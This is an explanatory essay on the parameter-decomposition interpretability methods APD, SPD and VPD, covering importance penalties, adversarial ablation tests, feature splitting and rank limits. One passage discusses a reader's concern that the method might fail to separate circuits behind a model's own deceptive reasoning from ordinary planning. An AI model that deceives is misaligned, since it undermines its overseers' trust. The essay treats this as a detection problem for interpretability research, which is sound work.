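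Unlike top-k, this arrangement penalises spreading weights across more components. If SPD splits the second column of W into pieces of 60% and 40%, an input with feature 2 needs both pieces, so both have an importance of 1 and the penalty doubles from 1 to 2. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this holds for any p. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, penalises the size of its activations. It could replace one latent at strength 1 with two at strength 0.5, and a squared penalty would then fall from 1 to 0.5.

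SPD has two further advantages over top-k. A subcomponent's importance only limits how much of it SPD may remove, so a lower importance doesn't shrink the subcomponent's weights. Random masks are almost never exactly zero, so even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 keeps receiving gradients and can recover from a mistake.

However, each small network receives only one number from one position. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* illustrates the problem with the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". At the word "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, but a small network must give both the same importance if their activations are the same. The paper therefore switches to importance functions that take in more context. The SPD paper had already raised the related difficulty that a subcomponent's importance may depend on what later layers do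 with its output, which is information that SPD's networks never receive.

### A large network that judges what counts as used

VPD replaces the many small networks with one large transformer. For each position in a text, the transformer takes the activations that enter all 24 decomposed matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and produces an importance for each of the 38,912 subcomponents. It has eight layers, twice as many as the target model. It is also bidirectional, so unlike the target model, it can use later words when it computes importances for an earlier one.

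The dimensions in the VPD paper imply that this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about nineteen times as many as the roughly 28 million in the matrices it helps to decompose. The transformer, which nobody has interpreted, determines which parts of those matrices count as used.

Using a large network to predict importances is reasonable because the predictions can be checked. An importance is a prediction about what would happen if someone removed part of the model, and researchers can test it by removing that part. If they could test every combination of ablations directly, nobody would object to the amount of computation, and the large network is a substitute for that search. It also makes sense for the network to look ahead in the text, because the word "bank" may matter only if a later word depends on it. Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar point about SPD, which in theory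 works with any method of predicting importances. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, where a very powerful encoder raises the worry that a feature exists only in the encoder's own computation.

But a powerful importance network could perform some of the target model's computation itself. For example, a decomposition's last layer might have one subcomponent for each possible next word. An importance network that had computed the correct answer, "Paris", could mark only the subcomponent for that word as important, and the model would then predict "Paris". The explanation would list only that subcomponent and omit the computation that led to the answer, which would have taken place in the importance network.

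In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a danger of this sort. They write that training the model to reproduce its outputs with the importances themselves as masks would make near-perfect scores trivial to achieve, and that such scores would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the computation. Mechanistic faithfulness protects against this, as it does with the lookup table, where restoring the subcomponents for "London" and "Rome" would spoil the prediction. How well it works depends on how thoroughly VPD searches the possible masks.

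Even if every importance is correct, the list of subcomponents used for a sentence doesn't explain why the sentence needs those and not others. To find out which ones a new sentence needs, the reader has to run the importance network again. The VPD paper also gives a simpler measure, the subcomponent activation, which is the amount the subcomponent reads from the incoming activations, scaled by the length of the direction it writes. Anyone can calculate this from the target model and the subcomponent. It doesn't replace the importance, because a subcomponent can respond strongly to an input and have its effect cancelled later.

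Sometimes there is no single right answer for the importance network to find. Suppose two subcomponents each contribute 1 to a sum, and a later step caps the sum at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The input needs one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Real networks may contain such backups. The SPD paper cites evidence of "self-repair", in which the rest of a language model compensates when researchers remove a part. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also cautions that ablations are not truly causal, because the parts of a model interact.

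### Setting the strength of the penalty

The coefficient β sets the weight of the importance penalty relative to the other losses. Bushnaq and colleagues note that if unused mechanisms had no effect on the output, and training involved no noise or rounding, any β above zero would favour the right decomposition. In a network with superposition, however, unused mechanisms do have small effects, and β determines which effects are too small to count.

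A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that removing a fraction s of a subcomponent adds Ks² to the reconstruction error, so that complete removal costs K. With masks drawn evenly between g and 1, the average cost is K(1 − g)²/3. If the importance penalty is βg² (that is, p = 2), the total is smallest at

g = K / (K + 3β)

For a subcomponent with K = 0.03, this gives an importance of 0.91 when β = 0.001, 0.5 when β = 0.01 and 0.09 when β = 0.1, even though the subcomponent contributes the same amount in all three cases. With p = 1, the same calculation produces a sharp cut-off, and the importance is exactly 0 whenever complete removal would increase the loss by less than 1.5β.

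Bushnaq and colleagues tested a range of coefficients on the toy model with 100 features and 50 neurons. They presented one feature at a time, at a strength of 0.75, and recorded the importance of every subcomponent. At the best setting, each feature needed exactly one subcomponent of the matrix that feeds the neurons, and no two features needed the same one.

When the coefficient was too low, a single feature used far more subcomponents of that matrix than necessary, although they still added up to the right weights and gave the right output. When the coefficient was too high, each feature's own subcomponent had an importance well below 1. SPD could then remove part of a subcomponent the model needed, which raised the reconstruction error.

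A third fault at the high settings was that SPD broke the model's output matrix into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature. The best setting had found 50, and every input used all of them. This looked like the feature splitting that parameter decomposition is supposed to avoid.

Most of that splitting came from an implementation detail. A clamp that is flat below zero gives no gradient, so a subcomponent whose score falls below zero can get stuck. To prevent this, SPD gave the clamp a slight slope below zero, so that a raw score of −5 became −0.05 instead of 0. The masks could then be slightly negative too, so the network sometimes ran with a small reversed copy of a subcomponent. The SPD paper had argued that this should usually be harmless for a subcomponent with no influence on the output.

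The VPD paper reports that negative masks made training unstable. VPD clamps the importance at 0 when it runs the network, and uses the slope only to calculate gradients, and only where the gradient would raise the score. With this change the spurious splitting largely disappears, so the sweep is poor evidence that a strong penalty splits components. The trade-off between importance and reconstruction error remains, because the two losses oppose each other.

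VPD also lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p = 2, small importances add very little to the loss: ten subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 together add about as much as one with an importance of 0.32. At p = 0.4, the same ten add about four times as much as one fully used subcomponent. A smaller p brings the loss closer to a count of the subcomponents an input uses but makes it harder to optimise, so training starts with the larger value. For the two interchangeable subcomponents described above, the loss at p = 2 is lowest when each has an importance of 0.5, which hides the fact that one would be enough. At p = 0.4, keeping one and dropping the other gives a lower loss.

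β is still hard to choose well. The SPD paper reported that its method is much less sensitive to β than APD is to k, and β is clearly better in one respect, because it penalizes each active component but lets the number of them vary between inputs. But the VPD paper, after work on a language model, lists the coefficient among its most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

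Without a known answer, researchers have to rely on indirect signs that β is about right. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that the decomposed model performs almost as well as the original, and that the remaining error is no larger than interference from superposition could explain. Most inputs should also have some subcomponents with an importance of 1. A more demanding check is to insert a known mechanism into the model, such as a layer that copies its input unchanged, and see whether the method recovers it. These checks can rule out bad values of β, but a range of values can pass them, and different values in that range give somewhat different lists of used components.

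The VPD paper proposes making this choice visible with a future importance function, which could give each subcomponent a cut-off, the level of accuracy at which a description has to start including it. A reader could then move from a short, rough account to a longer, more exact one within the same decomposition. This would show how much of the model's behaviour a short account leaves out, but it would not explain the parts with small effects.

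### Mechanisms that nearly every input needs

The importance penalty can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one mechanisms. The correct split has one subcomponent for each. Another split adds up to the same matrix but mixes the mechanisms, so an input that needs either mechanism requires both subcomponents.

If the penalty charges 1 for each used subcomponent, the correct split saves 1 on every input that needs exactly one of the mechanisms. It saves nothing on inputs that need both or neither. If each mechanism is needed on a fraction f of inputs, independently of the other, the average saving is 2f(1 − f):

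| Share of inputs that need each mechanism | Cost of correct split | Cost of mixed split | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 0.0198 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

At 5%, the penalty for the mixed split is almost twice the penalty for the correct one. At 99% it is only 1% higher, and other losses and training noise can easily hide that difference. At 100% the two penalties are equal, so nothing in the method favors the real mechanisms. The copying layer is an extreme case. Every input uses the whole layer, so any set of perpendicular axes divides it equally well.

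VPD finds some subcomponents that almost every input needs. In one attention layer of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent of the query matrix that is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and one of the key matrix that is causally important on 99.8%. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine which positions to take information from. Together, these two subcomponents make several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one.

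The evidence for this role is good. The pair interacts strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. When the researchers ablated a range of query subcomponents, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

This result shows that the penalty doesn't prevent VPD from finding a mechanism in constant use, but not that VPD could separate two such mechanisms in the same matrix, which would be harder. The two subcomponents here belong to different matrices, so VPD could not have mixed them with each other. Most of the other subcomponents in that layer matter on only a fraction of tokens, which also makes a nearly constant one easy to tell apart.

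A reader raised this problem in an online discussion of VPD, arguing that the method seemed to depend on each component affecting only a small share of tokens, whereas the circuits that matter most for safety may be useful on many. One example was a circuit that helps a deceptive character in a story avoid getting caught. It might be active on one token in 10,000 while a model learns to predict text, but on far more tokens if later training led the model itself to deceive.

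One of VPD's developers replied by pointing to the two attention subcomponents. The developer agreed that the method would have trouble with many circuits in the same layer that were all active at every position of every prompt, but expected the problem to be much more manageable if the circuits were sometimes inactive. In theory, separating them would lower the training loss, but the developer didn't know whether VPD could currently separate two circuits in a real model when both are active on a large share of tokens.

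The calculation above partly supports both sides. In principle, the penalty can handle a circuit active on one token in 10,000 or on half of all tokens, where a correct split saves the most. Its ability to separate a circuit from its neighbours depends on how often the circuit is active without them. If a model's deceptive reasoning and ordinary planning were always active together, the penalty could not separate them, however rare both were. Researchers might get around this by choosing texts on which only one is active, but they would first need to suspect that the two were different.

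## Testing whether unused components are really unused

If a component has an importance of 0 on an input, removing it should not change the output for that input. Removing only that component is not enough to test this, because thousands of components are typically unneeded on a given input, and removing one of them may be harmless only while certain others are present.

### Every mixture must give the same output

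Mechanistic faithfulness, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it in the VPD paper, requires the output to stay the same when we keep any of the unneeded components at full strength, shrink any others by any amount and remove the rest.

SPD and VPD both describe a mixture with masks, whose lower limit is the importance g. The exact formula is

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a number from 0 to 1 that the tester is free to choose. If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the network runs with 60% of the subcomponent. As r goes from 0 to 1, this mask goes from 0.2 to 1. For an unneeded subcomponent, g = 0 and the mask is simply r.

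Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask and adding up the results gives a new version of each weight matrix, W′(r). The condition is then

f(x; W′(r)) ≈ f(x; W) for every choice of r

where f(x; W) is the network's output on input x with weights W. Here r stands for a whole list of numbers, one for each subcomponent at each position in the text. For a single text of 512 tokens in the VPD paper's language model, the list has about 20 million entries.

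### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded components together and compare the outputs. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another adds −5. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would count them as unneeded. But removing only the first lowers the output by 5, removing only the second raises it by 5, and halving the second raises it by 2.5. Under the stricter condition, neither can have an importance of 0, and Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

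Removing components one at a time would not be enough either. This would detect the cancelling pair but miss the pair of backups from the previous section, where either component can be removed, but not both.

Whether a cancelling pair counts as removable also depends on how we group its parts. If both parts belong to one rank-two component, a single mask m multiplies both, and their contribution is 5m − 5m = 0 for every m, so the component is removable. VPD trains rank-one subcomponents first and groups them afterwards, so during training it tests the two parts with separate masks. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test somewhat stricter than necessary, and that they don't know whether it matters much in practice.

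### What the condition rules out

The earlier lookup table, which has one component per datapoint and a leftover to correct the sum, passes the simple test but fails the strict one. In the version where each of five features appears alone 200 times, an input with feature 2 uses one copy of the second column and gets the right hidden vector, (0.309, 0.951). The other 199 copies and the leftover, −199W, cancel on this input. If we remove only the leftover, the hidden vector becomes 200 times the correct length. If we keep the leftover and remove the 199 copies, it becomes 198 times the correct length and points the opposite way.

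The condition works here by raising the table's importance penalty. The table could still pass if all 200 copies and the leftover had an importance of 1 whenever feature 2 appeared, but the penalty (taken as a plain count) would then rise from 1 to 201. The true column passes with a penalty of 1, so the penalty strongly favors it during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues want this property because it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the components in a set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. If the condition holds, running the network with both sets gives the right output on both inputs. The lookup table violates the condition because two datapoints with feature 2 have separate components, each correct alone, that together give twice the right output. If the components are the true columns, adding the column for feature 3 changes nothing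 on an input that contains only feature 2.

Researchers hope to explain single prompts first, combine those explanations into explanations of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and continue until they cover the whole network. Without the condition, thousands of correct explanations of single prompts might not combine into a correct explanation of anything larger.

### Random masks and what they miss

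Nobody can check every r, so SPD draws its values uniformly between 0 and 1. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. VPD also uses random draws but varies which matrices they affect. For each position in a text, it masks a randomly sized subset of the 24 decomposed matrices, from one matrix to all of them, without extra computation.

With unlimited draws and zero error, this would enforce the condition exactly. In practice some error always remains, and its average over random masks can be small even when the error for particular masks is very large.

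Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents, all with an importance of 0, each keep less than a tenth of their strength. A uniform draw produces this combination with probability 10⁻²⁰. The whole VPD training run covered about 13 billion token positions, so random masks would almost certainly never have produced this combination.

Uniform masks also have nearly the same average strength from one draw to the next. Each unneeded subcomponent keeps half its strength on average, and with 10,000 of them, the mean across subcomponents is nearly always within 0.01 of one half. A random draw therefore almost never tests the network with most of the unneeded subcomponents gone, which is the case readers of the explanation care about most. The researchers compared two VPD runs that differed only in whether they included an adversary, and the adversary helped most at small values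 of r, where little of the unneeded subcomponents remains.

Random masks had been good enough for many toy models, but on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that training without an adversary produced decompositions with serious hidden faults. A deliberate search could find masks that the importances permitted but whose reconstruction error was worse than random.

### Searching for the most damaging mixture

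VPD adds such a search to training. It starts from a list r, runs the masked network and measures how far the output is from the target model's. It then computes the gradient of this error with respect to every entry of r, moves each entry a little in the direction that increases the error, and brings any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. Repeating these steps is called projected gradient ascent.

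For the cancelling pair, the output is 5r₁ − 5r₂. If the search starts at r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.5, the output is 0.5 instead of 0. Raising r₁ and lowering r₂ both increase the error, so the search moves to r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, where the error is 5. If it starts at exactly 0.5 and 0.5, it doesn't move, because the gradient of the squared error there is zero. In the example with 20 subcomponents, the search doesn't depend on a lucky starting point as long as shrinking each subcomponent makes the output slightly worse.

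A thorough search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD keeps its list r from one batch of texts to the next and improves it three times per step, while the subcomponents and importances change in response. During training, every position of every text in the batch has its own entries in r. VPD also keeps the random masks, with equal weight. They mainly stop training from stalling early on, but also prevent it from worsening results on ordinary mixtures to improve the worst ones.

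Subcomponents trained against a continuing search might settle where that search can make no further progress, even though worse masks exist elsewhere. For evaluation, the researchers therefore start a fresh search on each batch, give it more steps and require it to use the same r for a given subcomponent on every text.

They measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they disagree. Random masks on random subsets of matrices gave a divergence of about 0.24. A fresh search over 128 texts of 512 tokens gave much larger values as Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it more steps:

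| Steps of the search | Divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the target model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that token a probability of 0.44, and a divergence of 3.84 would mean a probability of 0.02. The researchers were surprised that the masked model's text was still not complete nonsense after 20 steps.

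The later figures are far worse than uniform guessing would give. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. The average at 160 steps is more than twice that, so the masked model must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The search produced this result by altering only the parts that the decomposition had labelled as unneeded. Adversarial training made such masks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

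These figures are also lower bounds, because gradient ascent can miss the worst masks. How far it searches depends on the size of each step as well as the number of steps, so "robust to 20 steps" applies only to the particular search used. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive and suggest directing it towards promising mixtures, such as switching on the components that another text in the batch needs. A better search would probably make the present decomposition look worse, but training against that search might produce a better decomposition.

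### Short explanations that fail the test

The choice of test strongly affects how complicated a single prediction appears. Even simple prompts tend to need hundreds of subcomponents, so the VPD researchers prune the list further for one prediction at a time. They keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importances for one prompt, requiring only that the chosen prediction be preserved.

Bushnaq and colleagues did this in two ways. One used random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's training. The other used the importances as the masks, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 was always completely absent. This second method is the simple test again, since it doesn't measure what happens when some of the discarded parts return.

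In one case they gave the model the text "< u , v >". After "v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. Adversarial pruning kept 158 subcomponents for this prediction, and pruning by importance masks kept only 14. The smaller set predicts the bracket correctly on its own terms but fails completely under adversarial masks. (The model also predicts a closing bracket after "u", with a probability of 0.119, and adversarial pruning kept 162 subcomponents for that.)

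A further experiment shows that the difference isn't only due to one test being harsher. The larger set includes five output subcomponents of one attention layer, at the position of "v". When the researchers removed these from the original model, the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the adversarially masked version of the larger set gave almost the same probability, 0.021, but removing them from the version with importance masks left it at about 1. Someone relying on importance masks would have concluded that the five subcomponents were irrelevant, although the model can hardly make the prediction without them.

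A second case used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two kinds of pruning kept 150 and 6 subcomponents, and the researchers then tested each set with all three kinds of mask:

| Subcomponents kept | Importance masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

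The set of six passes the random test even more easily than the simple one. A third set, pruned with random masks alone, had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks, so pruning with random masks did not prevent the problem.

The high scores are suspicious because, with only six subcomponents, the model assigns "her" a higher probability than the complete model does. The set probably leaves out both the subcomponents that make other words more probable and those that suppress these words. When the search switches some of the competing subcomponents back on, nothing counteracts them. The larger set is also incomplete, since its adversarial score is below the complete model's 0.586.

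The sizes of the two sets are hard to compare directly because the researchers used different penalties on importance. The penalty was about eleven times stronger for the set of 6 than for the set of 150, and twice as strong for the set of 14 bracket subcomponents as for the set of 158. This difference may account for some of the gap. The search might also have exploited accidents of the prompt, since with only one prompt it cannot share its masks across texts, and this would force extra subcomponents into the larger set. To limit this, the researchers let the search control only subcomponents that the original decomposition had marked as important somewhere in the prompt, and drew the other masks at random.

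Neither concern applies to the removal of the five attention subcomponents from the original model, which involved no search, so it is the most persuasive evidence here that the short explanation omits parts the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on finding circuits by masking has the same fault. That seems likely wherever researchers looked only for the smallest set of components that reproduces an answer, but the experiments cover only a few prompts in one small model.

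### How much robustness is too much

Even a perfect decomposition might not survive every possible mask. Under superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise, most of which cancels because it has no common direction. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search can undo this cancellation by removing the circuits whose noise points one way and keeping those whose noise points the other.

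Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 1 or −1, which has little effect if the network's real signals are much larger. Random masks leave the total about the same size or smaller. But a search that keeps only the roughly 5,000 positive circuits produces a total of about 50. This worst case grows in proportion to the number of circuits, while the typical total grows only with its square root, so the gap is wider in larger networks.

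To keep the worst error found by this search down to 1, a decomposition could treat only about 200 of the 10,000 circuits as unneeded, because removing the negative half of those 200 already raises the output by 1. It would have to count the other 9,800 as used on every input, which would keep the error small under any mask but make the list of used components useless as an explanation.

This is why the evaluation makes the search use the same choices across texts. Circuits that happen to raise the output on one text are no more likely than others to raise it on the next. In this example, a single set of circuits chosen for 128 unrelated texts could raise the output by at most about 3.5 per text on average, instead of 50. The search can still find a real fault, like the leftover in the lookup table, because removing the leftover spoils every datapoint.

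Sharing also resembles how people use a decomposition. In an example from the VPD paper, someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the components that matter only in biological contexts. The same components then stay removed whatever text the edited model is given. If that set happened to match the interference on some unrelated text, one answer would go wrong, but a systematic fault could change the model's behaviour on many subjects.

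Interference like that in the example therefore doesn't account for the divergence of 40.2. That figure is an average over the whole batch, from a search that used shared masks, so the damage cannot be an accident of one or two texts. Real interference may be less random, with some circuits pushing the same way on many texts, and this could explain part of the divergence. But Bushnaq and colleagues believe much greater robustness is possible, and they list its absence among the method's limitations.

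They don't know exactly how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people are likely to perform, and on which data, and requiring the decomposition to withstand those. An edit that does result in a fragile mixture may do little harm if it affects only a few inputs.

This is sensible for a single planned edit, which researchers can test directly before relying on it. It helps less with the larger aim of merging explanations, because each merger creates an untested mixture and there would be many mergers. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

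The effect of inactive circuits on the output shows only under very unusual combinations of ablations, so Bushnaq and colleagues accept an explanation that is "mostly" faithful. This choice leaves part of the unexplained residue spread thinly over thousands of components with an importance of 0. The adversarial results show that the current decomposition also leaves something less harmless in those components.

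### Whether components split as capacity grows

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues name this ablation condition as the key reason parameter decomposition should avoid feature splitting, the division of broad latents into narrow ones. In the earlier SPD paper, they used APD's argument that extra components would stop the components' sum from matching the network's weights, and supported it with a toy model that contains an identity matrix.

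The newer explanation is better because the Delta component makes VPD's total exact no matter how many subcomponents there are. Apart from the penalty on Delta's size, nothing about the sum discourages extra subcomponents.

The ablation condition tests whether subcomponents marked as unimportant are really unused by allowing them to be restored. The earlier layer multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. Suppose we give each of five evenly spaced directions v its own subcomponent, 5vvᵀ. For an input along the first direction, (1, 0), the first subcomponent alone produces the correct output, (5, 0). If we mark only that one as important, the importance penalty is half what it would be for the two subcomponents the layer really needs. But restoring just the neighbour at 72 degrees changes the output to about (5.5, 1.5), which is too long and points 15 degrees away from the right direction.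 Restoring all four others gives (12.5, 0). The narrow subcomponents can pass the test only if all five count as important, which is three more than the layer needs.

The importance penalty discourages splitting one subcomponent into pieces that are always needed together, but it rewards feature splitting, where each input needs only one of the pieces. Only the ablation tests discourage feature splitting.

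To see whether splitting happens in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of their language model with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents as the original run. They counted a subcomponent as live if it activated at least once per million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, although the number available rose from about 19,000 to about 156,000. (Elsewhere they report about 10,000 for the original run, but that count is based on average importance.) The quality of the reconstruction and the number of subcomponents needed per input also stayed roughly constant, so the extra subcomponents went unused. By contrast, nearly all the latents were live in transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

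This is strong evidence against splitting in that model, and the researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because all the runs combined the ablation tests with the importance penalty and a constraint on the sum. SPD's models showed no splitting with random masks alone. Removing the tests, the penalty and the constraint one at a time would show which is responsible.

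The researchers also looked for splitting directly, by comparing the write directions of components in smaller and larger decompositions. They counted two components as a match if the cosine similarity of these directions was above 0.5, where 1 means identical. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the larger transcoder, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the run with four times the original capacity.

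The second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48, just below their threshold. We should expect few double matches when even single matches are uncommon. The steady number of live subcomponents is therefore better evidence. It shows that VPD doesn't keep dividing the network more finely when it has room for more subcomponents, although different runs can still divide it in different places.

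## Keeping each component simple

The trivial decomposition, whose only component is the whole network, sums exactly to the network's weights but explains nothing. It also passes the ablation tests, because it has no unneeded components for a search to switch back on. Bushnaq and colleagues give this case in the VPD paper as the reason for requiring components to be simple.

A training procedure can't measure simplicity directly, so each method uses a substitute. APD penalises the singular values of its components. SPD fixes the rank of every piece at one. VPD keeps that limit and also penalises pieces that are needed for many inputs.

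### APD's penalty on singular values

A matrix's singular values are the sizes of its perpendicular rank-one parts. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Ideally, APD would minimise the total rank of the components it selects for an input, but rank jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful gradient. Braun and colleagues instead penalise

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_clm|^p

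where λ_clm is the m-th singular value of component c in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if APD selected the component for input x and 0 if it didn't. The inner sum is a power of a quantity called the Schatten norm. The exponent p was 1 in the smallest toy model and 0.9 in the other trained ones. With p = 0.9, a matrix with one singular value of 2 costs 1.87, while a matrix with two singular values of 1 costs 2, so the penalty favours fewer parts.

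But the penalty also falls when a singular value shrinks without reaching zero, so making a component smaller reduces the penalty even if its rank stays the same. In the two toy models of superposition, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were only 0.893 and 0.935 times as long.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a mechanism has length 1 and p = 1. If one component holds all of it, each input that uses the mechanism adds a penalty of 1. If that component instead holds 0.9 of the mechanism, and a second component that APD never selects holds the other 0.1, the two still sum exactly to the mechanism, but the penalty falls to 0.9 because APD penalizes only selected components.

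The selected component now gives a slightly wrong output, but a small shortfall adds very little error. If the output error is (1 − s)² for a component of length s, and the penalty is 0.2s, shrinking s from 1 to 0.99 raises the error by 0.0001 and lowers the penalty by 0.002. The total is lowest at s = 0.9. A smaller penalty coefficient would reduce the shrinkage, but in this example any coefficient above zero would cause some.

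In the toy models, the sum of the components still matched the target weights, so the missing 11% and 6.5% must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component had picked up small amounts of several mechanisms, because features in these models interfere with one another and reproducing some of this noise helped the components match the target's output. In the toy model with 100 mechanisms, they attribute much of the shrinkage to the spreading caused by setting k too high.

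A reader of such a decomposition would identify the right mechanism but underestimate its strength by about a tenth. The error is easy to notice in a toy model because the true length is known. In a language model, the remaining tenth would be scattered among components left out of the explanation of that input, and checking the sum would not reveal the error.

### Rank-one pieces instead of a penalty

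SPD has no simplicity penalty. Each subcomponent is a single product uvᵀ inside one matrix, so its rank can't exceed one however large it grows. The largest matrices in the VPD paper's language model are 768 by 3,072, so each of their subcomponents takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with about 2.4 million for the whole matrix.

The shrinkage almost disappeared in the SPD paper. Bushnaq and colleagues measured average length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010 on the same two toy models, and 0.992 and 1.031 on two variants with an extra layer. They explain that the importance penalty penalizes the need for a subcomponent and not its size, so shortening a subcomponent doesn't lower the penalty. They also point out that APD's simplicity and faithfulness losses conflicted, since components that are too short can't add up to the target weights unless others make up the difference.

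This explanation is convincing, but the comparison doesn't test it in isolation. SPD also dropped top-k selection, which Braun and colleagues had blamed for some of the shrinkage, and replaced the gradient estimates.

The drawback of this solution is that it splits a mechanism of rank two, or one that extends over several matrices, into pieces. SPD leaves grouping these pieces to a later step. In its toy models, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together, so they didn't need a general procedure for grouping them.

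Rank also depends on how a network distributes a computation across layers. If one network carries out a computation in a single layer and another spreads it over four, the second has four times the total rank, or at least four subcomponents instead of one. Braun and colleagues wanted a measure that would treat the two alike, and acknowledged that rank doesn't, because it is only meaningful relative to the layers. SPD has the same bias. The SPD paper suggests that a future subcomponent could have one rank-one matrix in every layer, and that other losses might favour single layers less.

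### Grouping the pieces

The VPD paper adds an explicit grouping method based on the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best account of data is the shortest. APD's inventors had derived their aims from the same principle. To describe what a network does on one input, we have to name the components it uses and describe what each contains. Naming one of k components takes log₂ k bits, and describing its contents takes more bits the higher its rank.

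VPD first rounds the importances to 0 or 1 and counts a group as used wherever at least one of its members is. The cost of a grouping is then

L_MDL = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is used, k is the number of groups and r_i is the group's total rank. The constant α sets the price of each unit of rank.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that a name costs 10 bits, and α = 1. Two rank-one subcomponents are each used on 100 tokens. Apart, they cost 200 × (10 + 1) = 2,200. As one group of rank two, they cost 12 for every token on which either is used (ignoring the tiny saving from having one group fewer):

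| Tokens on which both are used | Cost apart | Cost as one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 2,280 |
| 50 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 1,200 |

Here grouping the two is optimal once they share more than a sixth of their tokens. With α = 5 they would have to share more than half, and with α = 45 more than nine tenths. At α = 0 the optimal grouping puts everything in one group, which brings back the trivial solution, and as α grows without limit every piece stays separate. The choice of α therefore largely determines what counts as one mechanism.

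The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time until only one is left. It chooses each merger at random, but strongly favors those that give a lower value of the objective it is minimizing. At the end, it goes back to the stage at which further merging stopped lowering the objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that they didn't tune α carefully and that their groups may not be the best ones. The method also groups only subcomponents that matter on the same token. An induction head, which continues a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence, compares a query at the current token with keys at previous ones. Its query and key subcomponents may never be in use at the same position, so the method could fail to group them even though they belong together.

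They rarely used the groups, because most single subcomponents already seemed interpretable. Grouping also didn't make the pieces much more repeatable. When they ran VPD several times with different random seeds, a single rank-one matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 to its best match in another run, and a group had 0.32. Most of what the paper reports about its language model is therefore about rank-one pieces, and it is still largely unknown which pieces together form a mechanism.

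### Two mechanisms in one rank-one matrix

A rank limit stops a component from holding many independent directions, but one direction can serve several purposes. Suppose one mechanism reads direction v and writes u, and another reads w and also writes u. Their sum is

uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ

which again has rank one. The same happens if two mechanisms read the same direction and write different ones.

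In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give a larger example from theoretical work on superposition. A network with layers 21 neurons wide contains 64 circuits, each of rank one within a matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share exactly the same source neurons or the same target neurons. The eight matrices in a group sum to another rank-one matrix, so eight rank-one matrices can replace all 64.

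None of the earlier requirements rules out this merging. The eight matrices have the same sum as the 64. Whichever circuit is active, the network needs only one matrix in either version, so the importance penalty is the same and removing the other matrices does no harm. If two circuits in a group were occasionally active together, the penalty would even be lower for the merged version, which would use one matrix where the separate version uses two.

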